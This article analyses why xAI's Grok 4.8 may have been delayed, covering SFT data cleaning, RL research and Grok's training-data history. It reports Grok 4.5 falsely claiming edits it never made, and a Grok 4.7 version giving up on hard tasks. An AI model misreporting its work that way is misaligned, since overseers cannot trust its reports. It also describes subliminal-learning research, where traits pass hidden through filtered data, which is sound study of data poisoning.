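Musk's release dates seem to be less accurate the further ahead he gives them. He was right about Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 when he named a release a day or a week ahead, with the model nearly finished, but he missed by more than seven weeks when he gave a date for a model still in pretraining. His ten-day forecast for Grok 4.7 falls between these in both notice and error. This pattern would make sense if most surprises come after pretraining, when people can first see how the model behaves on real tasks. It is also a reason to distrust his early dates for Grok 4.8, which he gave before anyone could have known how its RL would go.

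His forecasts about quality have been somewhat more accurate. He said Grok 4.7 would beat Grok 4.6 in every respect, and it did on all eight tests for which xAI's release post gives both models' scores. By mid-September he was also ranking Grok 4.7 modestly, level with Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1.

Musk had hoped that Grok 4.9 and Grok 5 would match and then surpass the leading models. Neither was out by early December, and neither was Grok 4.8, which was supposed to come before both. These forecasts haven't failed yet, but they have become harder to fulfil because xAI's competitors kept releasing models while Grok 4.8 was in training.

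The change is visible in the rankings. In August, Artificial Analysis placed xAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. By 4 September, before Grok 4.7, Meta had also moved ahead of xAI. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. The announcement names no Grok model among the leaders, so if Artificial Analysis had tested Grok 4.7 by then, the model was at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

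## Why would cleaning fine-tuning data hold up a model?

Deleting bad examples from a dataset is quick, but finding them takes longer. The only sure way to learn whether the model is better without them is to train it again and compare, and RL has to wait until that is done.

### Why SFT copies faults

For a request x and an example answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, this is the total penalty that SFT reduces:

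L = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one token, given the request and the answer so far, and the training software adds up L over all the examples. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a small open model by a team at Zhongguancun Academy, describes counting the penalties for the model's reasoning, answers and tool calls, but not for user messages or tool outputs.

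No part of L depends on whether the answer is right, so where the examples disagree, the model learns the proportions. Say 2% of the examples make a certain mistake at a point where the other 98% do the right thing, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the mistake. The average penalty at that point is

−0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q)

This penalty is lowest at q = 0.02, where it is about 0.098. A model that made the mistake only once in a thousand times would be better, but it would get a higher penalty of 0.139, and training would push it back towards 2%.

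A 2% error rate can spoil most long agent jobs. If the same choice comes up 50 times in a job, and one mistake is enough to spoil the job, the model will spoil about 64% of its jobs. At a 0.2% error rate, it would spoil about 10%.

Flaws can also be much more common in one subject than in the dataset as a whole. If 20,000 of a million examples are flawed, the overall rate is 2%. But if all 20,000 concern time zones, and only 40,000 examples do, the model will get time zones wrong about half the time.

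### A cleaning pipeline, step by step

Removing duplicates is a sensible first step because it takes little compute and leaves less data for the later steps to check. Duplicates matter because L is a sum, so an example that appears 50 times has about 50 times the influence on the parameters, as do any mistakes in it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage method for pretraining data that would suit SFT data too. The software first computes a short fingerprint of each document and finds exact copies by matching fingerprints. It then uses a technique called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping runs of tokens and condenses them into a short list of numbers, to quickly estimate how many runs two documents share. Finally, it compares likely duplicates more closely by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. The Beam developers wanted speed and accepted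 that the software would delete some documents that weren't duplicates.

Developers next remove questions from the tests they will use to judge the model. The ZGCM-1 team looked for shared 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive words or tokens, and deleted any SFT sample that overlapped by more than 50% with a test question or its reference answer. Beam's developers used runs of 13 tokens and deleted any document that contained at least 30% of a test item's runs. Neither rule reliably catches a reworded test question. Removing test questions can also lower a model's scores without making the model worse, because the old scores were too high, as Grok 4.5's CursorBench score presumably was.

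Checking the answers is the step most likely to find real mistakes. For code, the software runs the example against tests, as with `median`. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. *MMFineReason* (2026), which describes a dataset of reasoning about images, reports that checks on length and format removed about 1.2% of the samples and comparison with known answers removed roughly 20%.

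Agent traces need a stricter check, because a trace can end in the right answer after several failed tool calls. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) kept traces about video questions only if the answer matched the reference and the necessary tools had run without errors. If the answer was free text, a model had to judge it equivalent to the reference with at least 90% confidence. For command-line tasks, a program can inspect the computer's final state. In one ZGCM-1 experiment, 15,748 of 22,309 such traces passed, and the other 29% failed.

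A program can't test many answers, such as explanations or polite refusals, so developers have a model grade them. In *DKL* (2026), a model rated question-and-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. This cut the two sets from 2,694 pairs to 1,867, but removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had found badly formed. The ZGCM-1 team instead sorted samples into tiers by accuracy, reasoning, safety and usefulness for teaching, and sent the borderline ones for further checks. A model may also score its own work too generously, as NVIDIA warns about a translation project in which one model both translated the documents and scored the results.

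People can read only a small part of a large dataset. At five minutes each, a million samples would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Reviewers therefore read a selection and use it to correct the automatic checks. The ZGCM-1 team did this for the reasoning data it used before SFT. A strong model audited the output of the team's filtering scripts, and people checked some of it. The team then revised the scripts and tested them on held-out samples. Reading a selection is a good way to find common faults, but if 0.2% of the samples are flawed, a reviewer who reads 1,000 will find about two and could easily find none.

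Filtering changes the mix of tasks in the dataset because it removes more of some kinds than of others. Rebalancing means adding samples where too few are left and cutting back where there are too many. The right mix isn't obvious in advance. The ZGCM-1 team trained models on several mixes and found that too many long reasoning examples made the model wordy and worse at following instructions.

The last step is to retrain the model and see what changed. When the ZGCM-1 team pruned about half of its candidate samples, the average score on six tests rose from 67.78 to 68.83. The score on one of the six, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose by 10.10 points. If the average weighs all six equally, the other five scores fell by a combined net 3.8 points. The developers then had to decide whether to accept that trade-off or go back and adjust the filters.

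### What a good filter throws away

An example with invented numbers shows why developers don't just make the filters stricter. A filter checks 1,000,000 samples, of which 2% are flawed. It catches 90% of the flawed samples but wrongly drops 5% of the good ones.

| | Before | Dropped | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good samples | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |
| Flawed samples | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
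| All samples | 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 933,000 |

The filter cuts the share of flawed samples from 2% to about 0.2%. But 73% of the samples it removes are good, because good samples were far more common to begin with.

A second filter of the same quality would do far worse. Even if its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would remove 46,550 good samples to catch 1,800 more flawed ones. That is about 26 good samples lost for each flawed one, compared with fewer than three for the first filter. In practice it would probably catch fewer than 1,800, since flaws that survive one filter tend to be hard for similar filters to detect.

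Losing 5% of the good samples matters because the filter usually doesn't drop them at random. Correct answers to hard tasks are long and unusual, so they look more like mistakes than correct answers to easy tasks do. If 100,000 of the good samples concern hard tasks, and 40,000 of the 49,000 wrongly dropped samples are among them, the filter has removed 40% of the most useful material in the dataset.

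Even a filter that identifies wrong answers perfectly can remove useful training examples. *Hint Tuning* (2026) collected 1,000 reasoning traces, of which only 421 ended in the right answer, and trained one model on all 1,000 and another on the 421. The model trained on all 1,000 did better on two mathematics competitions, scoring 50.0% against 43.3% on one and 53.3% against 33.3% on the other. The paper's explanation is that failed attempts at hard problems still contain useful habits, such as splitting the problem up and checking intermediate results, and that the filter had removed mostly long attempts at hard problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the better model also had more than twice as many examples. The gaps are also small in absolute terms, at two problems and six, since each competition had 30 problems. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trace with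 a wrong answer is a bad example.

### Why RL doesn't repair the damage

A developer might hope to leave the faults in and let RL train them away, since RL does check whether answers work. The trouble is that RL can only reward what the model sometimes does. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

This is 33.7% at a success rate of 5% and 7.7% at 1%. So if faults in the SFT data cut the success rate on hard tasks from 5% to 1%, the share of those tasks that RL can learn from falls by more than three-quarters.

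The developer can make up for this with more attempts, but they are expensive. NVIDIA used 16 attempts per task in the main RL stage for its Nemotron 3.5 models. With that many, the chance of at least one success would rise to 14.9% for a model with a 1% success rate and 56.0% for a model with a 5% rate. The 1% model would need 41 attempts to match the 5% model's chance with eight, which is about five times the computing for every task. When each attempt is an agent job that runs for an hour or more, it may be cheaper to stop and fix the SFT data.

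However, better SFT data doesn't always raise the score after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared models trained on varied examples with models trained on repeated ones. On a standard mathematics test, the models trained on varied examples scored about 5% lower after SFT but 5.94% higher after RL. The authors also warn that easy or very similar examples can produce high SFT scores that poorly predict the result after RL.

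Longer training on the same examples has a similar effect. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained versions of a screen-navigating agent with one to five passes through the same SFT data, then applied RL to each. The version with one pass started RL with lower rewards than the others but finished with the highest.

Both results fit RL's need for attempts that differ. Repetition makes a model more certain of one way to do a task, which helps it on the day of the SFT test, but then its eight attempts look alike and tend to succeed or fail together. (The formula above assumes independent attempts, so it is too optimistic about such a model.)

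A team that relies on a quick test straight after SFT may pick the wrong dataset. To compare two datasets properly, it has to train a model on each and take both models at least some way into RL, which is a problem when there is a deadline.

### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

How much a poor SFT stage limits the final model depends on what RL can do, which researchers have debated since April 2025. That month, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k for a large k measures which problems it can solve at all.

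The team tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

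An invented example shows how both things can be true. Before RL, a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 60% and never solves B, so its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the new one would solve only A.

Guessing probably doesn't explain the starting model's success over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 that the starting model solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The curves also crossed in code, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass every test.

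In the same experiments, SFT on reasoning traces from a stronger model had a different result. The fine-tuned model beat its starting point at every k in the comparison, so it had gained new abilities as well as reliability. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites a later study by Matsutani and colleagues that also found SFT can increase the number of different correct solutions a model produces.

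Liu and colleagues replied in May 2025 with a method called ProRL. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argued that a model trained with RL for long enough can solve some problems that the base model fails even after a great many attempts. On this view, Yue and colleagues had tested models whose RL had stopped too early.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models, including ProRL's second version, with their starting models on physics and mathematics, giving each model eight attempts per problem. Yang divided the gain from RL into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. The third part, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points.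 When the token limit was tight, 82% of the change came from finishing in time. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, by sampling more attempts and reading the answers, and confirmed that result for only five.

ProRL's second version does better under a looser definition of "unsolvable". Yang's main figure leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but on which it sometimes ran out of tokens. With those included, newly solved problems add 6.7 points for ProRL. Some of them may just need more tokens, but the dispute depends partly on which problems count as unsolvable.

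Other papers disagree with one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a $3 experiment on 30 problems. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts. The paper calls this decisive, but 30 problems are too few to settle much. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for RL that introduces tasks in a planned order. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated.

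Sharpening explains more of the measured gains so far, at least for fairly small models on problems with short answers. That may not hold for Grok 4.8, which is far larger and which xAI is presumably training on agent tasks that take hours. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might do more with longer training and interaction with an environment. If RL mostly sharpens, xAI's SFT data helps determine what Grok 4.8 can do at all, and releasing the model with poor data would waste much of the RL. If RL can add abilities given enough time, poor data mainly makes training slower and more expensive. Either way, xAI has a reason to fix the data before RL starts.

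### How much good data is enough?

The idea that a small, carefully built SFT dataset can beat a large one goes back at least to LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 chosen examples, and it learned to answer requests well. They concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that SFT mostly teaches it a style of response.

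That was before reasoning models, whose example answers can run to many thousands of tokens. Recent results still tend to support the same conclusion. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number, and that adding examples sometimes makes a model worse.

*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on 5,000 of its mathematics examples matched one trained on 89,000 from an existing, heavily filtered dataset. With 7,500 examples, the model did 2.5% better. In medicine, a model trained on 1,000 examples came within 0.6% of one trained on 23,000.

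Their method saves time by judging reasoning traces by their opening tokens. A "teacher" model first writes only 100 tokens of each answer, usually restating the problem. The software then shifts the student model's parameters a certain distance from their normal values and measures the penalty, −ln p, on those tokens. A high penalty turns out to be a good sign that a problem is hard, so the software uses it to drop the easy problems. The teacher writes 1,000 tokens for each remaining problem, and the software groups the problems that affect the student in similar ways and picks evenly from the groups. The teacher then writes full answers only for the chosen problems.

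Jin and colleagues also chose a teacher whose wording suited the student, which probably accounts for part of the gain, and they tested small models on narrow subjects. A general model needs examples of everything from spreadsheet work to refusals. Even the 7-billion-parameter ZGCM-1 used 4.9 million SFT samples after cleaning. Jin and colleagues' results therefore don't show that xAI could have quickly replaced its dataset with a few thousand good examples.

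A company can also keep the questions and replace the answers. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA reused an earlier model's mathematics and science problems but had a newer teacher model, Kimi K3, write new answers to all of them. It also removed reasoning answers shorter than 5,000 tokens. The student model kept improving over several passes through the new data, whereas it had largely stopped improving after one pass with the previous teacher's answers. NVIDIA suspects that the new reasoning is denser, so a smaller model needs to see it more often. A company could fairly call such a revision extensive even if the original answers contained few errors.

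### What filters can't see

All the steps so far look for faults that are visible in a sample. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported one that isn't, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats, for example, and have it do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers. They filter the output to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining samples (10,000 in this version). When asked about its favourite animal, the copy names cats more often, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

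The filtering in the original number experiments was careful, removing between 23% and 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. For *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers asked a model with a favourite animal to paraphrase unrelated text, then used two model judges and keyword filters to remove any hint of the preference. Of the five traits they tested, two came through strongly, two weakly and one not at all.

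Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, a company that adjusts all the parameters may have little to worry about. But Cloud and colleagues found some of their clearest effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to the student learning a single shift in its internal activity, the same one that the instruction to love cats had produced in the teacher.

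Replacing SFT with RL may not avoid the problem. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model can also pass a trait to a student through its scores, even though the student never trains on text the judge wrote. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

This matters for companies whose models write training data for their successors, as Grok 4.5 did for Grok 4.6, which probably had the same base. Grok 4.8 has a new base, which may lower the risk. So far the experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, such as a liking for cats, which would not delay a release. But they mean that inspecting the samples, however thoroughly, cannot guarantee a clean dataset, so the developer has to train a model on the data and test that model.

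### Which steps take days and which take weeks?

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. For SFT, the team trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different setting for the size of the parameter adjustments, then spent about 12 hours evaluating them and choosing one. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days to make an improved model.

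Grok 4.8 is nearly 80 times as large, and xAI has far more processors, so the absolute times don't apply to it. The relative times are more useful. An SFT run is short, and a serious RL run can be several times as long.

Removing duplicates and test questions takes hours or a few days, and the Beam developers made their software fast enough to rerun whenever new data came in. Running short programs against tests is similarly quick. Agent jobs are slower. NVIDIA allowed up to two hours per attempt in one of its RL stages, and rerunning 100,000 one-hour jobs on 1,000 machines would take a little over four days. The time needed for human review depends on the number of reviewers. Twenty people working full time, at five minutes a sample, would need about a week for 10,000 samples.

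Cleaning takes weeks because the team has to write new answers and repeat the cycle. Jin and colleagues say that generating reasoning traces, filtering them and training on the result often takes weeks, a delay their method tries to avoid. If a team also needs some RL to judge each dataset, Olmo 3's training times suggest about a week per round, with two days for SFT and five for RL, not counting the time spent editing the data. Three or four rounds would then take most of a month.

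A bad batch of data delays a model by a few days if the lab finds it right after SFT, and by three weeks more if the lab finds it three weeks into RL. A single clean-up is therefore too short to explain a delay of five or six weeks, unless xAI had most of the answers rewritten, needed several rounds of cleaning, or found the fault late.

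## What is known about the data Grok was trained on?

Most of the public information about Grok's training data concerns pretraining or doesn't specify a stage, while Musk's claim in November was about SFT. xAI has described only one SFT dataset in any detail, the one for Grok 4.6. His claim is still plausible, because Musk and xAI's staff had been criticizing Grok's training data long before he announced the clean-up.

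### Musk's "garbage" and the human tutors

In June 2025, Musk complained on X that any model trained on uncorrected data contains far too much "garbage". He wanted the next Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and xAI would then retrain on the result. This was a plan for pretraining data, since an SFT dataset is far too small to cover all human knowledge. BestHub's *Inside xAI's Grok 4* reports that critics warned Grok could become a "Musk viewpoint amplifier".

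A model can correct a false statement only if it already tends to produce the true one. Where the model is wrong, or where its developer has pushed it towards one side of a dispute, using it to rewrite the training data would spread the same error through the whole collection and remove the documents that contradicted it.

There is no sign that xAI carried out the full plan. A year later, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a form that EU law requires, still listed public internet material as the model's primary source. The model-written text in Grok 4.6's supplemental training was a much more modest use of the same idea.

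The Pratt Perspective's *Grok AI* quotes xAI as saying that its first model, Grok-1, learned from internet text up to the third quarter of 2023 and from material provided by "AI Tutors". These workers label data, select content and help with fine-tuning, so their work is the closest thing to supervised fine-tuning on record from that period.

Business Insider first reported, based on leaked screenshots, that xAI had deactivated the accounts of at least nine senior people on its data annotation team in September 2025. They had worked in management, which oversaw about 1,500 tutors earning $35 to $65 an hour, according to Al-Sibai in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*. xAI didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment. That month, xAI also laid off more than 500 generalist tutors, about a third of the team, and announced it would expand its specialist roles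 tenfold.

The cuts could have damaged the SFT data, though nobody has reported that they did. Managers write the instructions that keep tutors consistent. Without those instructions, two tutors may handle the same kind of request differently, and SFT would teach the model to do both. Specialists are better at checking a proof or a contract, but a team of specialists may neglect the ordinary requests that make up most of a chatbot's work. However, Musk gave his explanation 14 months after the cuts, and by then xAI had replaced at least some of its SFT examples with model-written ones.

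xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an early glimpse of the SFT data itself. To teach the model when to refuse, xAI trained it on demonstrations of appropriate responses to both harmful and benign requests. The benign ones matter because a model that sees only refusals in training may start refusing harmless questions as well. The card doesn't give the number of demonstrations or explain who wrote them. xAI was also secretive about other data. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing which of its products supplied user data for training.

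### Complaints about the coding data

In the spring of 2026, the Financial Times reported that xAI's staff were worried about Grok's training data. According to Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*, they thought the data was lacking and that this had left Grok far behind Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tangermann includes no reply from xAI about the data. Musk said publicly that week that Grok was "currently behind in coding" and that xAI hadn't been "built right first time around", but he didn't blame the data in either remark.

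"Lacking" could mean that xAI had too little data, which a company fixes by adding more, or that the data was poor, which it fixes by cleaning. Over the next few months xAI added a lot of data, but Musk also talked about cleaning. In May, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he said that V9, the base model for Grok 4.5, had much better data cleaning than its predecessor, V8. He also said that the quality of the training data still limited Grok 4.2, which used V8.

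Musk had roughly agreed with his staff six months before he mentioned the SFT clean-up. He was comparing base models in May, so he was probably talking about pretraining data. We therefore can't infer from the improvement in V9 whether the SFT examples were any better, and xAI could have cleaned one collection thoroughly while leaving faults in the other.

When xAI launched Grok 4.5, it also cited investments in data filtering, including removing duplicates, scoring documents for quality and selecting subjects (quoted in Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*). These methods are standard for very large collections, so xAI was probably describing pretraining here too.

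### Claude's outputs and the lost data

In June 2026, The Information's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* reported that xAI had used Anthropic's technology to develop its own products and had kept trying to do so after Anthropic cut off access. The reporter, Grace Kay, spoke to six people involved with the work.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* reports that xAI spent months training its coding model directly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, a practice called distillation. Anthropic revoked xAI's access in January 2026, but engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service, Blackbox AI. According to the article, the pretraining team also shrank to fewer than five people, and four leaders of the coding work left within months. One employee accidentally deleted critical training data, losing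 two to three weeks of work.

The Decoder includes no reply from xAI. It reports that Musk had already admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this industry standard. The admission concerns a different competitor, but it makes the report about Claude easier to believe.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* separately supports the account of Anthropic's ban. It says that xAI's developers had been relying on Cursor to write code, which became known when they lost access to Claude. But using Claude to write the company's software is different from training Grok on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. The newsletter mentions distillation only as something Anthropic likely feared, so the claim that it happened depends on The Information's sources.

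Distillation of this kind is usually part of SFT, with the stronger model's answers used as examples. These examples can be very good, but they also include behavior specific to the other product. A Grok model trained on them might call itself Claude, for example, or try to call a tool that exists only in Claude Code.

Nobody has shown that examples from Claude remained in the data for Grok 4.5 or later models. In the July version of its EU summary, xAI says it generates synthetic data with its own models, "including Grok", and with "a combination of internal models". In August, SpaceXAI's second version of the *Public Summary* (2026) replaced "internal models" with "other models", and listed instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety among their uses. The change probably isn't an admission that xAI used competitors' models, because the question on the form covers both the provider's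 own unreleased models and other companies' models, and "other" could mean either.

The accidental deletion is the only reported data problem that set xAI back by a known amount of time. It happened too early to explain the delay of Grok 4.8, and The Decoder doesn't say what the data was for. Still, the two to three weeks lost are about half of the five or six weeks by which Grok 4.8 was late, judging by xAI's summer pace, so data problems could plausibly cause a large part of such a delay.

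### New data from Cursor and SpaceX

xAI's main remedy for its weakness in coding was Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion. In late June, Musk wrote that xAI had added Cursor's data to Grok 4.5 in "supplemental training", as Free Press Journal quoted him. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) confirms this and describes the data as anonymised records of how people work in Cursor. It also puts a stage of "targeted midtraining" between pretraining and SFT, which is presumably where the records went.

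As far as anyone outside xAI knows, the trillions of Cursor tokens were therefore not an SFT dataset. xAI could have used good sessions from the same logs as SFT examples, but it hasn't said that it did. The logs would have needed heavy filtering first, because a session may contain code the programmer rejected, an abandoned task, or a password pasted into the wrong file.

Cursor's logs may also contain a lot of text generated by the models of xAI's competitors. The data covers interactions between programmers and AI agents, and Cursor's customers could choose Claude and other outside models for those agents. Unless Cursor removed those models' output, xAI may have continued to train on Claude's responses after January without querying Claude directly. This is an inference, and neither company has published what it filtered out.

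On 21 July, Musk said that supplemental training for the 2-trillion-parameter model would also include a large amount of SpaceX's "world-class engineering data", according to IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026). He excluded anything covered by US arms export rules, which restrict sharing technical information about defence and space hardware with foreigners. A public model trained on such information could reveal it to anyone who asked the right question. IT之家 expected the rules to exclude guidance and control systems and the core technology of the Merlin and Raptor rocket engines. Manufacturing methods, materials science and the design of Starlink hardware could probably be included.

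On 4 August, Musk told investors that xAI would train Grok on SpaceX's entire dataset, basically everything the company had ever produced, 钛媒体 reported. Taken literally, this contradicts the July exclusion, so he was probably speaking loosely. By mid-August he was predicting that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after additional training on the SpaceX data, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

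It's unclear how much of this material xAI used. SpaceXAI credits Grok 4.7's improvements to a larger base model, a longer RL run on harder tasks, and training on the software around Grok Bot, without mentioning SpaceX's data. Grok 4.7 scored 64% on an electrical engineering test, compared with 53% for Grok 4.6. SpaceX's data might have produced that gain, but so could the larger base model and longer RL run, and xAI also ran Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting. Grok 4.6 scored 60% at that setting in August, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which leaves a gain of about four points for all the changes together.

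Engineering files would be hard to use for SFT. They record designs and decisions, but SFT needs requests and good answers, so someone would have to write the requests and often the answers too. Old files also describe parts that SpaceX has since redesigned. If export lawyers remove the most important half of a document, an example built from the rest may contain a confident answer that is missing a crucial step.

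### The Grok Build uploads

In July, a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was sending whole code repositories to Google cloud storage that the company controlled. A repository is a software project's folder, often including its history. In one test, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*.

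The uploads appeared to stop shortly after the researcher published the findings, although users hadn't installed an update. xAI said that it never retains traces or code from customers who have a zero-data-retention agreement, but the statement didn't cover other users' data. Musk promised that xAI would delete all user data uploaded until then, "completely and utterly". Axios noted that outsiders didn't know how many users the uploads had affected, how long xAI had kept the code, or whether anyone had accessed it. Customers also had no clear way to check that xAI had deleted it.

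None of this shows that the code reached a training set. xAI says in its EU summary that it may train on users' interactions with Grok, subject to their privacy settings, but a repository that a program uploads in the background is hardly an interaction in the usual sense. If some of the code did get into a dataset for a later model, Musk's promise would have obliged xAI to find and remove it. That would also be a form of data cleaning, but it would protect customers without necessarily improving the model.

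### Grok 4.6's SFT data

xAI and Cursor have said much more about Grok 4.6's SFT data than about any other model's. They had Grok 4.5 "regenerate" the traces at different levels of reasoning effort and with different agent harnesses, Cursor reported. A harness is the software that connects a model to files, tools and the user's screen. The subjects included science, software engineering and office work.

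The word "regenerate" implies that xAI already had a set of traces and replaced the answers. If so, it extensively revised its SFT data in the summer of 2026 and still released Grok 4.6 only 35 days after Grok 4.5. A second revision for Grok 4.8 wouldn't have to take longer, but it could if the faults were harder to find or if xAI found them only after training a model on the data.

The new traces could only be as reliable as Grok 4.5 and the models that checked its work. Grok 4.5's model card includes a test of whether the model claims to have made edits, fixes or other changes that it never made. Its reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. About one in six of Grok 4.5's reports therefore contained something false.

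If the traces had the same rate, 160 out of every 1,000 would have ended with a false report. If the checks caught 90% of these and dropped nothing else, 16 would remain among 856 traces, or about 1.9%. If the checks caught only half, 80 would remain among 920, or 8.7%. The real rate may well have been lower, because a test for false reports is likely to use tasks that provoke them. But a model checking traces could easily miss false reports, which read just like true ones until somebody compares them with the files.

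Grok 4.5 also guessed more than its predecessor. Its hallucination rate on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis was 54%, up from 25% for the previous Grok, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. (xAI's own figure of 0.98% comes from a different test, which counts unsupported claims in answers to ordinary factual questions.) Supervised fine-tuning on traces from a model that guesses would teach the next model to do the same.

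Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on most published tests, so any faults in the traces didn't ruin the model. Cursor said Grok 4.6 showed "improved behavior" straight after SFT. However, Grok 4.6 shared its base with Grok 4.5, and both belong to a 1.5-trillion-parameter family, according to its model card. Traces that worked for Grok 4.6 might work less well for the larger Grok 4.8.

### Which faults could xAI have removed?

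The faults in the last column are inferences from the kind of data involved. Nobody has reported finding them in the SFT data for Grok 4.8.

| Source | Known or likely use | Fault it could bring into SFT data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human tutors | Fine-tuning | Different answers to similar requests |
| Claude's answers | Coding models, probably in SFT | Another product's name, habits and tools |
| Cursor's logs | Supplemental training | Rejected code, abandoned tasks, passwords |
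| SpaceX's engineering files | Planned for supplemental training | Outdated designs, missing steps |
| Code uploaded by Grok Build | None known | Customers' private code and passwords |
| Traces written by Grok 4.5 | SFT for Grok 4.6 | False reports of finished work, guesses |

The traces written by a previous Grok are the best candidate. They are the only source that xAI has clearly put in the SFT data of a recent model, and xAI would probably use a method again if it had just used it. Cursor's logs and SpaceX's files are weaker candidates because xAI added them, or planned to, before SFT, and revising the SFT dataset wouldn't remove a fault that the base model had already learned from them.

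Traces can also become outdated. xAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with Grok Bot's harness, which launched in August, and planned to offer Grok 4.8 there first. A trace from July may use commands that the newer harness doesn't have, or may stop to ask permission where a Bot should continue. It would have been a good example when Grok 4.5 generated it, but xAI would now have to rewrite it.

An RL penalty made a version of Grok 4.7 abandon hard tasks and check its work poorly. IT之家 reported that problem in the same week that Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish pretraining. If xAI had used that version to write examples for Grok 4.8, the examples would have shown a model giving up early, and xAI would have had to replace many of them. The timing fits, but there's no evidence that xAI did this.

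xAI may also have removed examples that were perfectly good. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, and by 2026 SpaceX was both a listed company and Anthropic's landlord for computing power. It therefore had legal and commercial reasons to get rid of anything that came from Claude. Removing such examples might even have made Grok worse at coding until xAI found replacements.

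None of the public sources identifies the faults that xAI removed for Grok 4.8, and EconoTimes reports only that the revisions were extensive. A new EU summary might narrow the possibilities when Grok 4.8 comes out, because it would have to name the main kinds of data. But the summary form doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning data from pretraining data, and the only removals it covers are those of illegal content.

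## How much of the delay could the software rewrite explain?

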